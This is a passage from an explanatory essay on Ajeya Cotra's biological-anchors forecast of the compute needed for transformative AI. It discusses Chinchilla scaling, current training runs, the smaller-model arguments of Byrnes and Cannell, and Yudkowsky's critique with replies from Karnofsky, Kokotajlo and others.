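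The published medians also look inconsistent. The bands have the same shape, each starts 1,000 times higher than the one before, and the rest of the formula stays the same, so the medians should also be 1,000 times apart, with a factor of a million between short and long. But 1e31 and 1e38 differ by a factor of ten million. Epoch AI's summary gives 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37, so its outer medians differ by a factor of only 100,000. Both sets would make sense if the actual medians were about 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 and the two documents rounded the outer ones in opposite directions. Cotra also later ruled out training runs that use very little compute, which removed about 10% of the short band's probability and may have contributed to Epoch AI's higher figure for that band.

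Medians of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 FLOP correspond to 1e30 FLOP for each second of horizon length. The calculation with 6.5e14 data points gives 6.5 times as much, and 1e13 data points would give a tenth as much. Neither result has to match the medians, because Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. For example, if two independent numbers are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 1,000, each has a median of 10, so the product of their medians is 100. But the median of their nine possible products is 1,000.

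Cotra's distributions are lopsided too, because her estimate of the brain's computation has a long tail of high values. The parameter count also increases with the computation needed to run the model, and α enters as an exponent, so uncertainty about α has a greater effect for larger models. The remaining discrepancy is small by comparison, and changing α from 0.80 to 0.74 would remove it.

### The Chinchilla rule

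Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) revised the scaling law for language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so α is about 1. Given ten times as much compute, they would increase both about 3.2-fold, whereas Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text.

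Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Trainers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run length and took results for smaller amounts of data from partway through a run, before the learning rate had come down. Those results were worse than a run planned for that length would have achieved. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

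Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and about 4 for computing the gradients. By this rule, a model with 3e14 parameters would train on 6e15 tokens, which takes about 1.1e31 FLOP (6 × 3e14 × 6e15).

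Hoffmann and colleagues' published projections agree with this estimate. The largest model they cover has 10 trillion parameters and would take 1.3e28 FLOP to train. A model 30 times as large would need 900 times as much compute, or 1.2e31 FLOP. Reading its 6e15 training tokens at four tokens a second would take 1.5e15 seconds, or about 1.5 million lifetimes of 32 years.

That is close to Cotra's median for the short band, and the agreement is some evidence for her estimate because the rule comes from experiments she had not seen. The agreement does not support the other two bands, because a language model gets feedback on every token. Applying the rule here also means extrapolating from models of at most 16 billion parameters to one nearly 20,000 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, so the rule may overstate how large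 a model should be for a given budget.

Starting from GPT-3, with its 300 billion tokens, shows how much the choice of data law matters.

| Data law | Tokens for 3e14 parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Data grows as P^0.37 from GPT-3 | 5e12 | 8e27 FLOP |
| Data grows as P^0.74 from GPT-3 | 7e13 | 1.3e29 FLOP |
| Data grows as P^0.8 from GPT-3 | 1.2e14 | 2e29 FLOP |
| Data grows in proportion to P from GPT-3 | 5e14 | 9e29 FLOP |
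| 20 tokens per parameter | 6e15 | 1.1e31 FLOP |

The AI researcher Jacob Hilton estimated how this affected Cotra's forecast in a discussion started by *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a post by nostalgebraist (2022), a pseudonymous writer on language models. Hilton reasoned that if a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than existing ones, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies training compute by ten (100,000^0.2 = 10). He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for someone who relied on the neural network anchors. For a model 1,700 times as large as GPT-3, compute increases by a factor of 4.4. The increase in the table is larger, from 2e29 to 1.1e31, mostly because GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

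nostalgebraist replied that Cotra's distribution for α had already given substantial weight to values of 1 and above, so the finding should change her forecast less than it first seemed. The increase also depends on holding the size of the model fixed, which nostalgebraist considered a weakness of the method.

### Later studies of data scaling

Later research mostly supports growing data and parameters at about the same rate, but there is less agreement on the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind results, notes that other groups had also found that the two should grow about equally. One of those groups found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

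*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the best ratio of data to parameters stays nearly constant. In the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, one part of a model's prediction error shrinks as parameters increase, and another shrinks as data increases. If both parts shrink at about the same rate, keeping parameters and data in the same proportion at every scale reduces the total error with the least compute. The measured rates are close. If they differed, the best ratio would change as compute grew, and a rule that worked at 70 billion parameters could be badly wrong at 3e14.

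The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 as an empirical calibration based on real training runs rather than a value that follows cleanly from the fitted law. Developers also exceed it on purpose. A small model trained on far more text than the rule recommends takes more compute to train than a larger model of equal quality, but less to run.

For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to the number of training tokens per parameter. For 3e14 parameters, the estimate falls to about 3e30 FLOP at 5 tokens per parameter and rises to about 1e32 at 200. This range is narrow compared with the millionfold difference between the short and long bands.

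### Compared with training runs today

PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers now rarely publish such figures, so the size of today's largest run has to be estimated from a trend. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from PaLM's level in spring 2022, it would reach about 1e27 FLOP at the end of 2026. By the Chinchilla rule, 1e27 FLOP is the right amount for a model with about 3 trillion parameters, a hundredth of Cotra's median.

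A training run of 1e27 FLOP falls short of the short-horizon median by a factor of 10,000 in raw compute, the medium-horizon median by 30 million and the long-horizon median by 100 billion. But those medians are for 2020. If algorithms have since become about 730 times more efficient, 1e27 FLOP now achieves what about 7e29 FLOP would have achieved then, and the shortfall drops to a factor of roughly 14 for the short horizon, 40,000 for the medium and 140 million for the long.

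At the combined growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, training runs would reach the median estimate for the short horizon in a little over a year, for the medium horizon in four and a half years and for the long horizon in about eight. This assumes that spending on compute keeps rising as fast as it has, and that efficiency gains measured on today's models also apply to a model a hundred times as large.

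## The view that a much smaller model is enough

All the training estimates so far assume that a transformative model uses about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like designs, thinks a hundredth of that would be more than enough. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks a model can be much smaller than a brain if it trains on more experience. They disagree about how the brain stores knowledge, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

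### Byrnes's estimate of the computation

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, asked what hardware could run artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card then on sale, could run it at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a top gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

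Both probabilities apply about three years after researchers widely know how to build such a system, whereas Cotra's 1e16 is for a model built in 2020. The first model could need 1e16 and later models far less, so the two estimates conflict less than they appear to.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 signals crossing the brain's synapses each second. He lowers the top to 1e14 because he thinks 1e14 is a much better guess than 1e15 for the number of synapses, and that one signal per synapse every ten seconds is a better guess than one every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes uses 1 and suspects that even this is too high because, according to one account, the main cells of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) do little more than combine inputs with AND and OR.

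Neurons are physically complicated, but so are transistors. An accurate physical model of a transistor has dozens of adjustable numbers, yet an engineer who only wants to know what a chip calculates can treat each transistor as a switch. Byrnes also notes that a laptop takes orders of magnitude longer to multiply numbers by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor than by multiplying them directly. Someone who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip, which Byrnes guesses would save a factor of about 100.

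| Step | Cotra | Byrnes, preferred values |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e15 | 1e14 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 1 | 0.1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 1 |
| Adjustment from brain to model | × 10 | ÷ 100 |
| FLOP per subjective second | 1e16 | 1e11 |

Three of the five orders of magnitude between these results come from the adjustment. Cotra multiplies because she thinks human designs are worse than evolution's, while Byrnes divides because a chip needn't imitate neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100, but his main claim doesn't depend on it, because he treats 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound and a 4090 graphics card performs 8.3e13.

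### How much a brain stores

The graphics card must also hold the model's knowledge. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, or 1e11 bits, which is 0.001 bits per synapse. He reasoned from GPT-3, which he thinks would compress to about 100 gigabytes. He guesses that, on the subjects that people's knowledge and language models both cover, such as grammar, celebrity gossip and insects, GPT-3 holds a hundred times more than any person. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a similar comparison. A person's share of that knowledge would then fit in about 1 gigabyte. Byrnes assumes that it takes up at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold at most 10 gigabytes. A person who stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount.

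The brain may need so many synapses because they calculate as well as store information. If one fact is used in 1,000 calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it, whereas a chip can keep one copy and fetch it each time. For example, each patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately, while a convolutional network uses one set of parameters for the whole image.

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Storing those books alone might take 3 gigabytes or substantially more, so Byrnes raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes. He had also confused the amount of information a brain holds with its storage capacity. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up, so it can need far more capacity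 than it would take to store what it ends up knowing.

He left both probabilities unchanged because he thought his other guesses left enough room for error, and that keeping track of unlikely hypotheses probably involves less than 1% of the brain's signals. He had added no further corrections by August 2026. The second correction matters more for the neural network anchors than for his own question, because Cotra's 3e14 parameters describe a model during training. At one byte per parameter, 10 to 100 gigabytes would hold 1e10 to 1e11 parameters, 3,000 to 30,000 times fewer than her median, but a model might have to be much larger during training.

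Memory speed is another constraint. The 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second or 100 gigabytes 10 times a second, though 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes thinks most memories are inactive at any moment, which is why people need reminding of things they know, so a program might not have to read everything for each thought.

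Cannell objected that compact storage requires extra computation. A network that packs its knowledge tightly has to use nearly all its parameters for every calculation, while a larger one can use only the relevant part. If the chip has to hold the larger version and read one byte for each of 1e14 signals a second, it needs a hundred times the memory bandwidth of a 4090. A hundred cards could supply that. Together they could also perform about 8e15 FLOP/s, close to Cotra's estimate, but most of that capacity would sit idle while the cards waited for memory.

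Byrnes replied that if the brain used extra space to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but he estimated the reverse. He took 3e11 FLOP for GPT-3 to process one token and learn from it. He compared this with 0.3 seconds of thought in a tenth of the cortex, which takes 3e12 FLOP if the whole cortex performs 1e14 FLOP/s. GPT-3 is then ten times more efficient, but this result depends heavily on the assumed figures. At 6 FLOP per parameter, GPT-3 needs about 1e12 FLOP and is only three times more efficient. If the brain also performs 1e13 FLOP/s, as Byrnes's preferred values imply, the brain is more efficient.

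### Ability as size multiplied by experience

In 2022 Cannell proposed that the ability of a brain or an artificial network depends mainly on the total computation it performs while learning, which he called cumulative optimisation power:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations per cycle, which reflects the network's size, and T is the number of training cycles. A network a tenth the size can reach the same P with ten times the experience. Cannell assumes that the network is well designed and that its storage grows roughly in proportion to its training data. A tiny network therefore can't make up for its size with endless training, because it would run out of storage for what it learned.

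He calculated P for 17 brains, brain regions and artificial networks, from a worm to a human, and found that it ordered them roughly as people would rank their intelligence. That intelligence ranking is a matter of judgment, since no test covers both a lizard and a Go program. Comparing a brain region with a network that does a similar job is somewhat safer. His main examples are the visual cortex, which he compared with the image model in OpenAI's CLIP (trained on captioned pictures), and the regions that handle language.

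| System | Operations during learning | Storage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Owl monkey visual cortex | 1e21 | 1e12 |
| CLIP's image model | 1e21 | 1e12, without parameter sharing |
| Human language regions | 1e24 | 1e14 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | 3e12 |
| Chinchilla | 6e23 | 2e12 |
| Whole human brain | 1e25 | 1e15 |

Cannell ranked CLIP's image model between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human. Vision takes up about a tenth of the human brain, or 1e24 operations by his method, a thousand times as many as CLIP used. He estimates that classifying objects, CLIP's strength, involves only about a tenth of the vision system. Even compared with that part alone, CLIP used about a hundred times fewer operations.

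Training GPT-3 and Chinchilla took about 30% and 60% as many operations, respectively, as the human language regions perform by age 30. Cannell judged in 2022 that such models had mastered syntax and much of the meaning of language. He attributed their weaknesses in long-term memory, coherence and reasoning to their lack of counterparts to other brain regions, such as the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. He also cited brain-imaging studies in which the activity inside language models predicted activity in people's language areas. In some tests, the predictions were as accurate as the noise in the recordings allowed.

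Byrnes doubts that similar activity in the brain and an artificial network means similar computation. Suppose the visual cortex were a convolutional network, but scientists had invented only fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. They would find similar features in similar layers of the two and wrongly conclude that the cortex was fully connected.

### A worked trade-off

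By Cannell's figures, the brain's language regions have about 2e13 synapses and take in about 3 billion words, or 6e9 tokens, by age 30. Chinchilla has about 290 times fewer connections (7e10 parameters) and was trained on about 230 times as much language (1.4e12 tokens). Multiplying connections by tokens gives 1.2e23 for the brain regions and 1e23 for the model.

The same exchange can be worked out for the whole brain, which Cannell credits with 1e16 operations a second for 1e9 seconds, or 1e25 in all. Suppose developers spend 1e25 FLOP according to the Chinchilla rule:

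- Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 20 tokens per parameter, so 120 × P² = 1e25, where P is now the number of parameters.
- The model has about 2.9e11 parameters and trains on 5.8e12 tokens.
- At 2 FLOP per parameter and four tokens a second, it uses about 2.3e12 FLOP per subjective second.

This model has a thousandth of the parameters in Cotra's median estimate and takes about 4,000 times less computation to run. If Cannell is right, it should be roughly as capable as a person.

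Cannell later remarked that, by the Chinchilla rule, the human brain seems too big for the amount of data it receives in a lifetime. Evolution plausibly favored a larger brain because a smaller one would have needed far longer to learn as much, and early humans did not live long enough for that. A developer, however, can train a small model on thousands of years' worth of text in a few months.

The calculation depends heavily on how Cannell counts operations. He assumes 100 a second for each synapse, the maximum rate, although synapses carry only about one signal a second on average. He reasons that an ordinary chip would have to perform the idle operations too. If only actual signals are counted, a human brain performs about 1e23 operations by age 30, fewer than GPT-3 used in training, and GPT-3 would rank above a person on the scale. In his exchange with Byrnes, Cannell himself counted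 only actual signals and got 1e22 for the language regions, a hundredth of his earlier figure.

### Skills that may need size

Cotra suspected that some abilities appear only in large models, especially the ability to learn new skills quickly. She thought it plausible that a model much smaller than a mouse's brain, which has about 1e12 synapses, could not learn how to learn complex behaviour. If so, the models of 2020 learned slowly partly because they were too small.

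Byrnes agrees that people are much better than AI at working out how to do an unfamiliar task. He attributes this mostly to the brain's learning algorithm rather than to how much the brain stores, though he accepts that stored knowledge about how to learn plays some part. If he is right, a better algorithm would let a small model close the gap, whereas developers would have to build larger models if Cotra is right.

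Her argument also shows a limit to the trade-off Cannell later proposed. Developers can make up for a model's smaller size by giving it more experience during training, but a model starting a new job can't do another thousand years' worth of reading to learn how the company works. If the brain's size is what lets it learn from few examples, a small model could know as much as a person and still be slower to learn anything new. Cannell accepts part of this, since he thinks the brain probably gives up some computing efficiency to learn from less data.

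Cannell thinks the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, about four times larger than expected for a primate of our size, with a longer childhood and access through language to what earlier generations learned. He sees no special design in it that a network would have to copy. Size alone was not enough. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human, and Cannell attributes its lesser achievements to its faster maturation and to the open ocean, which offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools.

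### Whether a small model would have to beat evolution

Cotra thought it quite unlikely that a model running on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, with a similar number of parameters, would be enough for transformative AI. If it were enough, human designs would have to be much more efficient than the ones natural selection found. She saw no strong reason to expect that, and the record of other technologies was evidence against it.

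This is a serious objection to Byrnes's hundredfold saving, which would put his estimate in exactly that range. It is weaker against his upper bound of 1e14, which is only ten times lower than Cotra's estimate for the brain. He reaches that bound by assuming fewer synapses and slower firing. The objection is also weaker against Cannell, because by his count a language model needs about as many training operations as the brain regions that do the same work, so its design doesn't have to be better than the brain's.

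The human brain also did not evolve to do science. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Paul Christiano that a program with a brain much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any human. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could outcompete people at it. Byrnes found the chess claim plausible, since a strong chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. However, chess may be a poor guide to science, and Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does.

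Byrnes expects that leaving out abilities such as smell would shrink the model only a little, perhaps by a factor of two. He expects a larger reduction from the difference in hardware, because he thinks the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, exists mainly to compensate for slow nerve signals, a problem that chips don't have.

The disagreement has narrowed over time. If algorithmic progress since 2020 had all gone into making models smaller, Cotra's estimate of 1e16 would have fallen to about 4e14 by 2026, within a factor of four of Byrnes's upper bound.

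### What Byrnes and Cannell have written since

In June 2025 Byrnes extended his claim from running a model to training one. He expects that large language models will not reach superintelligence, but that a different learning algorithm, closer to the cortex's, will. He thinks such a system could learn from scratch on something like one gaming card, with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of PaLM's training compute is 2.5e21 FLOP, about what an RTX 4090 performs in a year at full speed.

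His main evidence is that the cortex has much the same structure throughout and that the human genome is too small to specify a very complicated algorithm. Nobody has found the algorithm yet, so nobody can measure what it needs. Progress since 2020 has come without it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes that progress to compute and the construction of giant data centres, which fits Cannell's premise that ability follows training compute. That progress doesn't rule out an undiscovered method that needs less compute.

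In 2022, Cannell forecast that AI would become roughly as capable as humans between 2026 and 2032, and gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2032. Training runs are estimated to reach 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026, which is a hundred times his figure for the human brain. It is also the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. She set that median a thousand times above the brain's own computation, partly because models lack the instincts that babies may be born with.

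Cannell later argued, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, against the idea that an AGI could become orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours. He believes the brain already operates close to the physical limits for a 10-watt computer, so he does not expect engineers to find much waste in its design. His case for smaller models depends instead on training them for longer.

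## The view that brain size does not tell us model size

Byrnes and Cannell expect much smaller models than Cotra does, but all three start from measurements of the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such measurements are useless for estimating model size. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, argues that brains and programs use computation too differently for us to infer one's requirements from the other's.

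The blogger nostalgebraist objects more narrowly that Cotra fixes the model's size in advance, so a discovery that improves small models does not move her forecast date earlier and can even move it later.

### Computation and watts

Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computation is no better a guide to how much computation AGI will need than the brain's energy use is to how much energy it will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers from this that an AI of human ability will need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. The energy comparison looks useless because people know how each system uses its energy. Neurons pump ions back across their membranes, while chips switch transistors. Nobody knows in similar detail how the brain uses its computation, and in 2021 nobody knew how the first AGI would use its own. Yudkowsky expects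 that anyone who learned both would find the two uses of computation as hard to compare as the two uses of energy.

In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, using methods very unlike ours. He therefore rejects Cotra's 1e16 FLOP per second and 3e14 parameters even as the midpoint of a very wide range.

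Yudkowsky is nonetheless confident that a skilled designer could match the human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain performs. One reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and by neuroscientists' rule of thumb, a task such as recognising a face can take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A processor that performs 1,000 operations one after another can imitate 1,000 slow units working side by side. The slow units can't always imitate the processor, because some calculations need each result before the next step can start. The brain may therefore do a huge number of operations just to make up for its slowness.

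This makes a smaller design plausible in principle, but doesn't show that developers will soon find one. A language model with 100 layers also takes only a few hundred sequential steps per token, although it can take many more by writing out a long chain of reasoning.

Yudkowsky also argues that evolution rarely gets close to the best possible design, especially for something as recent as general intelligence. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. But he also argues that energy use is a poor guide to the number of operations.

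The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy in the dialogue points out that if Cotra's estimate is predictably too high, it is at least an informative upper bound. If it isn't an upper bound, because a brain-sized network might not work at all, then it isn't predictably too high either. Yudkowsky concedes that this objection has some merit. He restates his position as two independent claims: we can learn very little about AGI from brain-based estimates, and his own views on AI suggest that Cotra's date is too late. His case against the estimate of model size has to rest on the first claim.

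### The forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil

Yudkowsky cites the record of earlier forecasts as evidence. Moravec began estimating the brain's computation in the early 1970s, when AI researchers' computers performed about a million operations a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought such machines were already powerful enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the machines were about a million times too slow.

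Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computation scientists understood best. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the calculation. The retina has about a million output fibres, each of which signals edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 1e9 instructions a second (1e6 × 10 × 100). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 1e14 instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 1e13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

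| Forecast | Operations per second | When the hardware would be available |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 1e12 | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | 1e13 | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, *Robot* (1998) | 1e14 | About 2030, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2e16 | 2023, for $1,000 |

The figures for Kurzweil come from Yudkowsky's account, which adds that Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer in 2049 to have ten billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky gives an earlier date for Moravec than the table does. He says *Mind Children* predicted strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 1e13 operations a second. The dates are compatible because a supercomputer reaches a given speed long before a $10,000 machine does.

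Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. He noted in 2004 that several supercomputers had passed 1e13 operations a second, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. By 2020 a $10,000 chip could perform about 1e14. Kurzweil was too optimistic. In 2023 an RTX 4090 performed about 1/240 as many operations a second as he had forecast $1,000 would buy.

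But no AI of human ability appeared in 2010. Yudkowsky goes further than the evidence when he concludes from this that the method was worthless. Moravec's date combined an estimate of the computation a mind needs with an assumption that the software would be ready when the hardware was. The absence of such an AI in 2010 refuted the assumption about software, but it did not show whether 1e13 operations a second would have been enough with the right program. Moravec later allowed time for finding that program. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines performing 1e14 instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some two decades after he expected them to be cheap.

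Cotra responded to Moravec's failure by adding the computation used in training. Yudkowsky replies that Moravec could not have known to include it. In 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it. A separate training phase that used millions of times more computation than a single run became normal only with deep learning. Cotra might likewise fail to foresee the next change of method.

This is a good reason for a wide range, but not obviously for a lower estimate. Astral Codex Ten points out that earlier forecasters had expected AI too soon, while Yudkowsky thought Cotra expected it too late. Yudkowsky replies that growing knowledge reduces the computation needed. Rerunning evolution would take about 1e43 operations, and training by gradient descent (adjusting parameters step by step to reduce errors) takes about ten orders of magnitude fewer. Later methods should bring the computation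 needed still closer to that of a single brain. He offers this only as advice for people who insist on using the brain, and describes evolution and the individual brain as two bad anchors.

### Whether computation is a better measure than watts

Holden Karnofsky replied the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power for computation, and if machines had shown insect-like abilities at roughly the power an insect uses. He would also want to see them starting to succeed at tasks like vision and speech as they came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power consumption. He thinks these conditions hold for computation but not for power.

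This answers the argument from watts. Observation can show whether a resource is a useful guide to ability, and researchers had observed that larger networks with more training did better. But that trend doesn't show how much computation it takes to match human ability. To estimate that, Karnofsky relied on comparisons with animals and on a judgment that scientists can use computation nearly as well as evolution did. He understood Yudkowsky to expect software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain, and would not bet on that for an AGI built in the coming decades.

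Readers of Karnofsky's reply argued over who had the burden of proof. One thought that evolution and human researchers search for designs in such different ways that Karnofsky had to show some connection between them. Another answered that researchers know about brains and copy them, so the two searches are not independent. Artificial neural networks are an example of such copying. This connection is looser than Cotra needs, because copying the general idea of a network of simple units doesn't determine how many units the copy must have.

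Karnofsky also argues that the anchors give a rough latest date for transformative AI and do not predict how developers will build it. If developers could afford to train a brain-sized network by a certain year, somebody would probably have built transformative AI by then, by that method or a cheaper one. This addresses the objection that the first AGI may use an unforeseen method. It also gives up much of the claim that Yudkowsky attacked, because a developer who finds a cheaper method may build a model of any size. Cotra instead treated her median as a rough central estimate, reasoning that other sources of error offset the chance of a cheaper method.

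The limit holds only if a brain-sized network would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably succeed, given decades of further innovation. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the scaling laws have mostly held without a change of paradigm. Karnofsky's argument is the stronger one on this point. However, the models have also gained from new training methods, and their success doesn't show that they need to be as large as a brain.

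### Old algorithms with more computation

Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that if this had been true in the past, then with 8 to 16 times the compute, a developer using only the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional Go players in 2015 and 2016. He thought this absurd, because in 2006 adding more layers to a network mostly made it fail to learn.

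In responses collected by Astral Codex Ten, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with Open Philanthropy, argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so hardware probably accounted for more of the progress. More hardware also lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with compute only up to a point. A new algorithm may do little better than an old one on a small computer, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving on a large one.

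Paul Christiano's figures for chess fit this account. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. But algorithms look much more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old ones could not reach it with any practical amount of compute.

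Yudkowsky's test therefore exposes a weakness. If more compute stops improving an algorithm past some point, "the compute needed with 2020 methods" may not exist for some abilities. Cotra partly allowed for this by giving a 10% probability to training taking more compute than any of her anchors predicted. Shulman's reply supports using compute to forecast progress in general, but it doesn't connect any particular amount of compute with human ability.

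Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found two of Yudkowsky's arguments persuasive: that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all, and that unpredictable changes of method are more realistic than steady progress. He still gave Cotra's estimate some weight because of Shulman's argument and Christiano's comparison of human artefacts with their natural counterparts, though he noted that the gaps between the artefacts and their counterparts varied widely and had changed over time.

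### The analogy with flight

To explain Yudkowsky's position, Alexander observes that planes don't fly by flapping their wings. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses the same example in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* to argue that the brain is relevant.

Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency do not show that transformative AI must be far off, because evolution typically produces designs like that even where a simple, inefficient one would do nearly as well for human purposes. Birds steer with muscles and feathers that adjust continuously, and they grow and repair themselves, but early aircraft flew with stiff wings, a propeller and a powerful enough engine. Someone who waited to understand everything about birds would have missed the invention of the aeroplane. Similarly, Kokotajlo says, the human brain would look just as it does even if transformative AI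 required only a simple neural network ten times the brain's size.

If Kokotajlo is right, a large enough network with enough training could make up for not knowing how the brain works. That weakens Yudkowsky's doubt about whether a brain-sized network could work at all, but developers would still not know what size to build. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had an engine of about 12 horsepower and weighed many times more than any flying bird, and nobody could have worked out either figure from a bird's weight. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the relation between weight, speed and lift came from physics. AI researchers have scaling laws that relate size and data to prediction error, but no comparable law that relates them to human ability. Kokotajlo himself says his case for using the brain and a human lifetime as an anchor is weak evidence.

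### A size fixed in advance

nostalgebraist's objection came up in a discussion of the Chinchilla result, which showed that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. Kokotajlo suggested that the news should bring forecasts nearer, since developers could now reach any given performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed that AI itself should arrive sooner, unless developers ran short of data, but pointed out that Cotra's forecast would move the other way. Her calculation takes the size of the model from the brain. If a model of that size needs more data than she thought, the estimate of training compute rises, and nothing in the calculation takes account of the improvement in smaller models.

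Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and about the same training compute. Suppose developers could scale up both recipes, keeping 20 training tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's and about one for Gopher's.

| Recipe | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's, at Cotra's median size | 3e14 | 3.2e14 | 5.8e29 FLOP |
| Chinchilla's, at the same size | 3e14 | 6e15 | 1.1e31 FLOP |
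| Chinchilla's, at a quarter of the size | 7.5e13 | 1.5e15 | 6.8e29 FLOP |

If the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla holds at this scale, a model with 7.5e13 parameters and Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters would outperform one with 3e14 parameters and Gopher's ratio. It would take about as much compute to train and a quarter as much to run. But a forecaster who keeps the size at 3e14 parameters and adopts Chinchilla's ratio has to raise the training estimate from 5.8e29 to 1.1e31 FLOP, or 19-fold. Effective compute would take about 2.3 years to grow by that much at the 3.6-fold annual rate that Cotra expected. A discovery that gives developers a better model for the same compute would thus delay the forecast by more than two years. The delay would be somewhat shorter for Cotra, who had partly allowed for a greater need for data.

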